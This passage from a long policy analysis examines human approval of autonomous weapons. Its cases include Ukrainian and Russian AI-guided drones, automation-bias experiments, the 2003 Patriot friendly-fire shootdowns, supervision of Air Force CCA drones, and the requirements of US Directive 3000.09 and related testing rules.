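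If this is accurate, people chose the area, selected the mode and launched the drones, but nobody chose or approved the individual soldiers. The choice of area seems to have been the main way of separating lawful targets from unlawful ones. A gate set to permit attacks on anyone found there would have allowed every attack. "Terminator mode" was presumably one of several modes, and the same drones could have flown with an operator in another. If so, people widened the permission by changing a setting.

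Nearly all of this depends on the account of Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Small Wars Journal thinks confirmation is unlikely because Kyiv's official position is that it doesn't field systems that select and engage targets without human involvement. The drones sent back no video, so any evidence of whom they attacked must have come from another source. Outsiders can't check whether the software recognised soldiers or attacked whatever moved.

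Mako writes that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception, but this is hard to reconcile with Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which describes the large-scale use of machine vision in the final stage of attacks, after an operator has chosen the target. The discrepancy may be partly due to terminology. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukraine had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon and that its military used "autonomous systems" and "unmanned systems" interchangeably. Meduza also cites Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying that Ukraine is testing AI in Crimea that selects targets independently. There are no reports of deaths from those tests.

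Kokhanovskyy's newer project, a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, does have an approval step. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the system requires humans "only at the last step" and describes this requirement as applying "for now".

### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On the afternoon of 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* gave the first official count as two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy. The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. On 24 August the New York Times reported that AI had guided the drone and picked its final target.

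The newspaper relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and the investigators who examined the wreckage. According to Meduza's summary, the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator link. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside them that held code and images of the terrain. The investigators said the code showed which kinds of object the software would recognise and attack.

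The evidence that no person was steering is good, though it all comes from one side in the war. Radio silence alone could also mean that an operator was controlling the drone through an optical fibre, and Euromaidan Press reports that Russia is testing a Molniya controlled this way. But the computers and the code make autonomy the better explanation. They also fit an earlier pattern. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites Ukrainian analyses that found another Russian type, the V2U, lacked the parts an operator would need to control it.

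It is less clear how much of the physical evidence comes from the drone that killed the three people. Meduza reports that officials described the computer in the drone that struck the city. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) refers to computers in the wreckage of other Russian drones. The New York Times photographed modules from two drones, which Nvidia confirmed were its Jetson Orin, but the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

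Accounts of the human role differ mainly in emphasis. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted with no human in the loop. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim." But The Insider reports that they directed the drone to a specific gas station, where the software was to pick out a propane tank. On that account, the software made the final selection, but attacking a gas station in a city was a human decision. People willing to make that decision might well have approved the propane tank too, if the drone had been able to send them a request for approval.

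The drone never reached a tank. It failed to get around a building near the gas station and exploded there, close to people who were sheltering. Neither the operators nor, apparently, the software chose the spot where the three people died. Requiring approval for the target would not have corrected the flying error, although refusing it in time might have kept the drone away from the building.

Russia removed the operator link from these drones because Ukraine can jam it. Without a link, the drone can't receive an approval or an order to stop after launch. A gate on such a drone could check only the permissions that people had loaded beforehand. The question of what to do when jamming cuts the pilot off no longer arises, because the designers decided in advance that the drone would attack.

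Nobody can strengthen a gate that a force doesn't want, so the proposed safeguards are outside the weapon. One is to restrict exports of components, but the Jetson Orin is a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia denies selling it in Russia and says it can't track what resellers do with it. In August, Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding one in a Russian cruise missile, with markings that dated it to March 2025, after sweeping Western export restrictions had begun. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a treaty with enforceable duties for states and liability for the companies that build these weapons. Mako prefers international standards for testing and accountability because adversaries might ignore a ban, but a government willing to ignore a ban could also ignore standards.

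These weapons are not yet in widespread use, according to AFP's November report in Gulf News, although analysts in the report say that Russia has deployed them in Ukraine and US forces have used them in Iran. Longer-range versions may follow. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), an investigation with the Molfar Intelligence Institute, describes Russian work on jet drones and cruise missiles that would find and strike targets without human involvement. The standard Molniya has a declared range of about 40 kilometres, so its operators' last decision is fairly recent when it strikes. A cruise missile can fly much further, so any permission it was given will be older by the time it strikes.

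## What the person giving approval can judge

An aircraft's authority gate can check that a pilot gave approval, but not whether the pilot had good grounds for it. Approval may be a poor safeguard if the pilot was rushed, poorly informed, busy flying another jet, or simply assumed that the software was right. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, even against other evidence, automation bias. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that this bias erodes an operator's ability to use a military system responsibly.

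### A surprising turn

Major Greg Search was the first US Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, the YFQ-42A. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026), he describes the first live flight in which the programme's autonomy software controlled one of these aircraft. The software had to hold an altitude and an airspeed while choosing turns that kept the aircraft inside an area marked on a map. Search writes that this would have been easy for a human or an ordinary autopilot. The aircraft made an inappropriate turn, and he commanded it onto a preplanned heading because another unexpected turn could have caused a mid-air collision.

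That override was easy to justify because the task was simple, an expert was on call and a safe heading was ready. Search doesn't expect those conditions in combat, where the tasks will be harder to judge. This kind of software is worth buying because it may find solutions its operator wouldn't, so an unexpected action may be a fault or a good idea. He gives the example of a patrol area that loses one corner. A human pilot would barely change the route, but the software might cut across the area to cover more ground, which could easily look like a navigation error to someone watching from another cockpit.

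Search has reviewed the three volumes of CCA flying manuals that Air Combat Command has drafted. He says operators still have no guidance on how to tell whether a machine that surprises them is "smart or broken". He wants them to expect surprises and judge each one on its merits.

That is reasonable advice for flying, because a pilot with enough room can watch an odd turn for a few seconds and then reverse it. It is much harder to apply to weapons. If the software nominates a target the pilot didn't expect, it may have detected something the pilot missed or misread a radar return, and the pilot can't let the attack proceed to find out which. Search excludes target selection and weapons use from the tasks he expects the software to take over.

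He also treats the operator's attention as limited. He says he can fly one drone at a time if he is landing it with a joystick, and potentially hundreds if he is managing patrols in fixed areas. But a fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy may be able to give a drone only one input every five minutes.

### When requests outrun the pilot

Review latency is the time between a request for approval and the person's answer. It includes any radio delay, the wait while the person finishes something else, and the review itself. An aircraft flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 75 kilometres in five minutes, so the busy pilot in Search could easily be judging a situation that no longer exists.

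More aircraft make the wait longer. Suppose each aircraft sends one request every four minutes, and the pilot needs 30 seconds to look at the track, compare the sensor readings and check for friendly aircraft nearby. The pilot is also flying a jet and can spend only half the time on reviews, which leaves time for 20 reviews in 20 minutes. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

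| Aircraft | Requests in 20 minutes | Review time needed | Requests left unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 5 minutes | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 minutes | 0 |
| 6 | 30 | 15 minutes | 10 |
| 8 | 40 | 20 minutes | 20 |

If N aircraft each send a request every T seconds, each review takes r seconds, and the pilot can spend a share s of the time on reviews, the pilot keeps up only while

N × r / T ≤ s

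With four aircraft, the left side is 4 × 30 / 240, or 0.5, which is exactly the pilot's limit. At one input every five minutes, the pilot in Search could answer four requests in 20 minutes, but a single aircraft in this example would send five in that time.

Averages also understate the problem, because requests tend to arrive together. If four aircraft detect the same enemy formation at once and each review takes 30 seconds, the last request waits 90 seconds before the pilot starts on it. If the gate refuses any request that has gone unanswered for a minute, the pilot can either review two requests properly and lose the other two, or give all four 15 seconds each. The second choice would look better in the gate's log, which would show four answers and no timeouts, even though each review got half the time it needed.

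A default to inaction protects against a pilot who doesn't answer, but it doesn't stop a pilot from answering too fast. It may even encourage hurried answers, because somebody may have to explain the lost shot whenever a pilot refuses for lack of time.

### Experiments on automation bias

Even with enough time, the pilot may simply go along with the software. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, to test how readily people do this. After five practice rounds, participants played ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, with its features partly or completely hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice. The researchers described its source as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or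 still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. A short introduction to AI could therefore make an operator more deferential than no introduction, though a difference of five percentage points is fairly small. When the AI and the human adviser had both been extensively tested, participants changed their answers more often for the human.

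Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since some of the advice was right. These participants also had good reason to want help, because they averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would average 2.5. Taking advice may be sensible for someone who can't do a task alone, and a pilot who can't see the target and has only the software's label is in much the same position. Deferring may be reasonable for that pilot, but the approval then adds almost nothing to the software's decision.

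In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets, who were training to become officers. Their paper, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice themselves. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the civilians did so in 9.0%.

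Those percentages seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right. For rounds where it was wrong, a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI gives error rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. By either measure, the cadets made this error about half as often as the civilians.

The cadets also took account of how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when it was extensively tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the civilians' rates barely differed between the two conditions (11.7% and 11.4%). A pilot ought to treat a new version of the mission software as the cadets treated the adviser, relying on it less until it has been extensively tested.

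Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference but say they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI and took the test three years after the civilians, by which time chatbots had become common. They were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right against the civilians' 52%. The statistical model adjusts for that gap, but it can't adjust for everything that distinguishes West Point cadets from young people in nine countries.

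The test was also very different from working in a cockpit. It took about 12 minutes, and nobody had spent months watching the AI be right. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people make more of these errors with automation that is consistently accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. If so, better mission software would make fewer mistakes, but the pilot would be less likely to catch them. The test didn't cover errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, a pilot might miss an airliner near the target because the software hadn't marked it.

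### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missiles destroyed two allied aircraft and killed three people. Patriot is a ground-based air defence system with two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only when an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system signalled the aircraft to identify itself, but the Tornado didn't reply, probably because its identification equipment had lost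 power without any warning to its crew. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

The crew had a minute to decide, longer than many pilots would get, but they had little information to judge with. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so they contacted headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and couldn't see the wider airspace. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had followed their rules, and US investigators found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

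Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) says they had the batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but not fire. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the 1970s and led the work on operators' vigilance after the shootdowns. The standby rule was a crude authority gate, and on 2 April the officer directing the batteries opened it by mistake. Radar interference had produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, one fired. The missile had no real target, and it hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

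US Central Command's investigators instead concluded that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Each site's report made the other sites more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command disciplined nobody. Hawley says an Army board had recommended a reprimand for the officer, which he considered unwarranted.

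In both accounts, the launch followed a human order. In Hawley's account, the officer didn't understand what the order would permit. In Central Command's, several people took matching reports as confirmation when the reports shared an error. A pilot approving a shot from a CCA could make either mistake.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every missile. If the software had mislabelled one friendly flight in a thousand as a missile, it would have produced 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so more than four-fifths of the warnings would have been wrong. An operator who trusted each warning because the software was right about 99.9% of friendly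 flights would usually have been mistaken.

The panel recommended more operator control. A 2003 Army briefing had already advised running the system manually (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, Government Executive, 2003). But firing quickly had also saved lives, since none of the nine ballistic missiles did any damage. After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley says this was often too slow to stop a ballistic missile and in effect took Patriot out of the war, but luckily Iraq fired no more of them.

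### Rejecting sound advice

A person can also make a mistake by overruling a machine that is right. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) contrasts Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's similar air defence system. Navy training and doctrine favoured the crew's decisions over the machine's. In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to the paper, Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a descending military aircraft.

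On this account, a gate that required both the pilot's approval and a hostile identification from the software would have blocked that shot. It would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot system identified the aircraft as hostile and the crew approved firing.

Rejecting sound advice to fire can also lead to deaths, because the target may then shoot down the crewed jet that the CCA was protecting.

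It is hard to say how often people reject sound advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice from the AI in 44.4% of the easier rounds and civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that this is much more common than following bad advice. The figures are probably too high. Only about half of the advice was correct, so if cadets had rejected correct advice in 44% of all the easier rounds, they would have rejected nearly nine in ten pieces of it. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. But their 516 cadet rounds are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. This also weakens their finding that whatever made cadets less gullible left them just as reluctant to accept good advice.

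### Mistakes without AI

People also attack the wrong target when no AI is involved, and anyone making a fair case for human approval has to admit this. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) is a first-hand account of one such attack. In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and getting closer. Snipers with high-power scopes reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

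Ramos had well-trained people, air support and several sources that agreed, but that agreement was part of the problem, as it was for the operators who mistook the F/A-18 for a missile. Ramos thinks an AI system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But Ramos wants AI to inform such decisions, not make them, because software matches patterns, while soldiers in close combat have to infer what people intend.

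Someone who favours autonomous weapons could use the same story to argue that if the machine makes fewer mistakes, it should make the decision. Settling that would require comparing people alone, software alone and the two together on the same realistic targets. The survey experiments didn't do this, since they drew the AI's errors at random and didn't test a real system.

Ramos also concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, where there is less clutter than on a city street. A CCA would do much of its fighting there. The Patriot cases are a reason for some caution here, because the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft even though it had no rubble or crowds.

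### What the remedies cost

A better display could show the evidence behind a label, how old it is and exactly what an approval would release. If Hawley's account is right, a plain warning that readying the launchers would fire them might have saved the F/A-18. A display could also show how thoroughly engineers had tested the current software, information the cadets used well. The main drawback is reading time. If the extra information added 15 seconds to each review in the worked example, the pilot could handle two aircraft instead of four. Sending pictures also takes capacity on a radio link that an enemy may be jamming. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can also increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding.

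Assigning each pilot fewer aircraft is the most dependable way to allow more time for each request. Going from four aircraft to two doubles that time. But it means either fewer uncrewed jets in combat or more people to supervise them, which defeats much of the purpose of buying them in large numbers. Someone on a tanker or on the ground could take over some of the reviews, but only while the communications link to that person worked. Close supervision can also be dangerous. Hawley warns that operators who insist on controlling every engagement could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack.

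Automation can free some of the pilot's attention by taking over other work. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary study in which participants flew a Rafale fighter on a strike mission in a simulator. They missed 33% of their strikes with no assistance, 12.5% with a conventional autopilot and 8.3% with an AI that offered to take over the altitude and heading. Their self-rated workload fell from 14.4 to 12.6 out of 20. Everyone flew the same mission six times, and the paper lists the AI sessions last in each set of three, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The AI helped with flying, not with judging targets, which fits the idea of automating flight so that the pilot can concentrate on weapons. But pilots become less familiar with the tasks they hand over, and Hawley writes that operators who no longer do a task themselves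 are slower to notice when something goes wrong and to step back in.

Training helps if it is long and difficult enough. Hawley wants operators to practise on hard cases until they learn when to trust the system and when to check it. That takes instructors, simulators and years in the same job, but the Army usually moves people on sooner. By 2017, the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and was teaching crews to question the system's labels. But it had not made the training much longer, and similar errors still occurred in tests.

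Hawley doubts that training can produce constant alertness. An Army general described the problem in 2004 as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Annett and Giordano also consider passive monitoring insufficient. The checkpoints they propose would keep people engaged, but each one adds latency.

Search proposes a manual for supervising autonomous aircraft of any type. It would rate each task by how hard it is for the software, using probabilities based partly on simulator results, and count a busy operator as an added difficulty. Pilots would then have something better than intuition for judging a surprise. But the probabilities would take a lot of work to produce and would hold only in conditions like those in the simulator. CCA's mission software also changes every few weeks, and Search points out that a bug in the latest update could undo the benefit of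 any amount of good training data.

The remaining option is to approve a plan in advance. People can then spend hours on the decision instead of seconds, using maps and intelligence, with colleagues who can question them. For a pilot who can give one input every five minutes, this may be the only practical option for most tasks. But the people giving approval are approving a kind of target in a certain area, without seeing the particular aircraft that the software will later find there.

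The Tornado's crew died partly because of such a decision. Long before the war, people had set Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile broadly enough to cover many types from around the world. The Tornado met those criteria when it began its descent. The RAF inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria might well have saved the Tornado, but on a CCA patrol they would also leave more cases for the pilot to decide in flight.

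## What US weapons policy and testing rules require

Under US policy, a weapon is autonomous if a pilot approves a kind of target in advance but does not choose the particular aircraft to attack. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not always require a human in the loop. It allows autonomous weapons, but senior officials must usually approve them first.

The Department of Defense issued the 2023 edition in January of that year. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War until 3 September to issue it and required a review every year. There was no public sign of a new edition by mid-August, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued one since, so some of the 2023 rules may be out of date.

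### Who selects the target

Under the directive, software selects the targets of an autonomous weapon, while an operator selects those of a semi-autonomous one. The operator may select individual targets or a "specific target group", a term first defined in the 2023 edition. A particular flight of enemy aircraft qualifies, but a model of aircraft does not. Paul Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 edition, considers this definition the 2023 edition's most significant clarification, writing in *Noteworthy*.

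Software on a semi-autonomous weapon can find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and guide the missile to its target. The operator only has to keep control of the decision to select the target.

General White's "pilot-defined parameters" could therefore put a CCA in either class. The weapon is semi-autonomous if the parameters specify one flight of enemy aircraft, and autonomous if they cover any hostile fighter in a block of sky.

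### Human judgment without a human in the loop

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not require a person to approve every shot, and the phrase "human in the loop" appears in neither the 2012 edition nor the 2023 one.

That standard applies to autonomous weapons as well as semi-autonomous ones. It can't require a person to select each target, because no autonomous weapon could then meet it. People can also exercise judgment earlier, when they decide where, when and against what to use the weapon. Scharre notes that the 2023 edition kept the phrase, which is central to the US position in UN talks on autonomous weapons.

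The directive doesn't define "appropriate", but it sets requirements for the operator's controls. They must be easy for a trained operator to understand, for example by showing which actions the operator performs and which the system does. They must also show the system's status and give clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

The Air Force's promise about CCA is therefore stricter than the directive. Letting a CCA choose its own targets would break that promise, but the Air Force could still comply with the directive by getting the necessary approvals.

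### Senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Two of them are the same at both stages: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

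Before development, the officials check that the design allows for appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. They also look for test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need a completed legal review, a system for monitoring changes in how forces use the weapon, and evidence that the controls and training work. Tests must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

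Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The two defensive exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, not people. Scharre counts aircraft as materiel, so an enemy jet would presumably qualify even with a pilot inside. Scharre also notes that the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles isn't limited to sudden or massed attacks. As written, the rules might require senior review for a CCA to protect the crewed fighter beside it, but not to protect another drone in the same situation. This is odd, and the drafters may not have had escort jets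 in mind.

Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's standards for human judgment, testing and legal review. The Pentagon's acquisition rules must also require officials to document why a weapon is exempt.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Scharre calls this an "escape clause". It became easier to use in 2023, because the new wording seems to let any one of the reviewing officials ask for a waiver, while the old wording required them to ask together.

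### Gated aircraft under the directive

The directive doesn't mention authority gates or authority levels, but its definitions are clear enough to classify the main designs. An aircraft that locks its weapons below a set authority level could belong to either class, depending on what it is allowed to do above that level.

| Design | Class | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot must approve each release at a particular target | Semi-autonomous | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
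| The software selects targets and fires unless the pilot vetoes the shot | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, unless a defensive exemption applies |
| Weapons lock below a set level, and the pilot must approve each target above it | Semi-autonomous | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
| Weapons lock below a set level, and the software may select targets and fire above it | Autonomous | Yes, unless an exemption applies |

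An aircraft that needs approval for each weapon release is semi-autonomous only if the approval covers a particular target or group of targets. Pressing a button to send a missile to search a valley for any tank would not be enough. The classification doesn't depend on how well the pilot judged the target, so a pilot who agreed to the software's suggestion after two seconds would still have selected the target. The directive separately requires controls that support "informed and appropriate decisions", and this is the requirement relevant to rushed approvals.

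The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, so a veto must give the operator enough time to use it. It would be hard to argue that an aircraft met this definition if it gave its pilot half a second to object. An aircraft that failed the definition would still be an autonomous weapon, but it would lose the exemptions for supervised defence.

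The directive covers weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, so an aircraft requires review if even one authority level lets the software choose its own targets. Locking the weapons at low levels doesn't by itself exempt the aircraft, even if it spends nearly every flight at those levels.

Under the directive, commanders also need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption. An order letting a semi-autonomous aircraft choose its own targets would therefore break the policy unless senior officials had approved that use or the Deputy Secretary had waived the review. But the directive does not require the aircraft itself to reject the order.

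An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. For mission software that changes every few weeks, someone would have to decide repeatedly whether the approval still applies, and the directive gives no numerical test for this.

### Ending an engagement or asking the operator

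The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time period, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. These two outcomes closely resemble an authority gate's abort and its request to the pilot.

Scharre notes that the geographic limit was new in 2023 and concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography. The 2023 edition also softened the standard of proof. Testing and training must now provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will behave as required, while the 2012 edition said they must "ensure" it.

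The requirement is only as strict as the limits people set, so a weapon permitted to search a large area for several hours might never need further human input. The directive also doesn't require a separate gate, so designers may put the rule inside the mission software.

A gate that never allowed weapons access would also fail to meet the policy. Under the directive's definition of failure, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission. The definition explicitly excludes reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

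The 2023 text omits the 2012 edition's rule against choosing new targets after losing contact. This makes little difference for semi-autonomous weapons, because choosing a new target would make them autonomous anyway. An approved autonomous weapon doesn't necessarily lose its permission to attack when it loses contact.

The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 8 June, would change that by barring weapons on uncrewed platforms, including autonomous weapons, from choosing new targets after losing contact. It would settle the dispute over whether jamming creates a safe zone by keeping weapons locked after contact is lost, except against targets that an operator had already selected.

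### What testers must measure and record

The Pentagon tests a weapon during its design (developmental testing) and again under realistic conditions (operational testing). Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for operational testing and for tests of survivability and lethality.

The manual defines autonomy more broadly than the directive does, covering any system with the authority to make decisions independently, whether or not those decisions concern targets. A CCA whose pilot approves every shot could therefore be an autonomous system under the manual and a semi-autonomous weapon under the directive. The broader definition is useful because a navigation error can matter as much to an attack as an error in choosing the target.

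Testers must keep a set of data that the developers never see, including unfamiliar and possibly erroneous inputs. They must test the AI as part of the whole system, with its human users. Among other things, they measure how often the system does its assigned tasks correctly, how often it does something unintended, and how quickly it responds.

The manual also requires testers to assess whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it exceeds its expected limits, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. These tests are close to what Major Search wants for CCA pilots, but the manual treats unexpected behaviour mainly as something to catch before it causes harm, while Search thinks some of it will turn out to be good ideas.

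Testing continues after a weapon enters service. Programme managers must set criteria for when to run new tests, and testers must support safeguards such as automatic alerts and reverting to earlier software or a safer mode.

The manual was written mainly for supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples. It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or to generative AI. The Pentagon plans to update the manual when methods for testing these kinds of AI mature. Until then, it doesn't cover software that learned air combat through reinforcement learning, although the directive's general testing requirements still apply.

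Neither the manual nor the directive requires testers to record the permission state. The manual requires them to document unexpected outcomes and emergent behaviour, which might include a gate that opened at the wrong time. The directive comes closer with its term "operating state", a variable or set of variables that reflects the system's status, but a programme would have to choose to include permissions in it. If it did, a software update that added a new authority level would create a new operating state, and the Pentagon's test director could order extra tests of it.

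Without such a record, a test can be hard to interpret. If a missile stays on the aircraft when nobody has approved a shot, the gate may have blocked a release command, or the software may never have sent one. If the missile launches after the pilot approves, the gate may have worked, or it may have been open the whole time. Testers can tell these cases apart only if they know which permissions were in force, which commands the software sent and when the pilot approved. The same record would show whether permission came back too early after a fault.

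Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 defence authorization act, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, is the act's main provision on autonomous weapons. It requires the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver under the directive or its successors. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The section also adds legal reviews to the reports Congress already receives on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons. LawAI lists the waiver rule among the act's notable AI provisions, along with a framework for assessing AI models. Section 1061 contains nothing about test records, so it doesn't fill the gap described above.

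Schiff's bill would go much further. It would require records of target selection data, the software's decision logic and the operator's actions, in enough detail to review an engagement afterwards. It would also limit each system's authorised actions, targets, area and time of operation, and forbid the system to widen those limits without explicit human authorisation. This would come close to legally requiring an authority gate, though the bill doesn't use the term.

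### Legal reviews of CCA designs

Even a weapon exempt from senior review needs a legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The US hasn't joined that treaty but has a similar policy, which the directive applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

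In *Compliance by Design I* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako examines how CCA software could help with such a review. Reviewers need to be able to predict, explain and trace what a system does. Anduril's Lattice turns a pilot's general instruction into tasks and proposes actions, but it doesn't authorise lethal force. It also combines sensor data on one display so the pilot can check its recommendations. Shield AI's Hivemind follows the ASTM standard for runtime assurance, using several independent monitors to keep the AI within set limits. It also keeps logs that reviewers could examine.

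Mako describes both as "human-on-the-loop" designs. But if the software can only propose an attack and a person must authorise it, most people would call that "in the loop". A reviewer would need to know which description is right, because the directive classes a weapon that fires unless someone objects as autonomous.

The analysis gives plausible reasons why a CCA could pass a legal review, but it mostly describes design features and doesn't show that they work in combat. Mako cites the flight on which a YFQ-44A switched between Hivemind and Lattice and completed the same mission points under both. This is good evidence that the aircraft flies predictably under either program, but weak evidence that either can tell a lawful target from an unlawful one. Mako also warns that compliance can't be assumed, because automation bias remains a risk, reviewers may have limited access to companies'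 proprietary algorithms, and those algorithms are hard to validate under jamming.

A weapons lock outside the mission software could make part of the review easier, because lawyers and engineers could examine a single release rule that covers every supplier's software. They would still have to review how each program identifies targets, since the pilot's approval may depend on that identification.

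### Whether the definitions need updating

Noah Tan argued in Just Security in July 2026 that the Pentagon's definitions need an update but not an overhaul. Bondar and Mande, writing at CSIS, make the more fundamental criticism that the directive neglects autonomy in command software.

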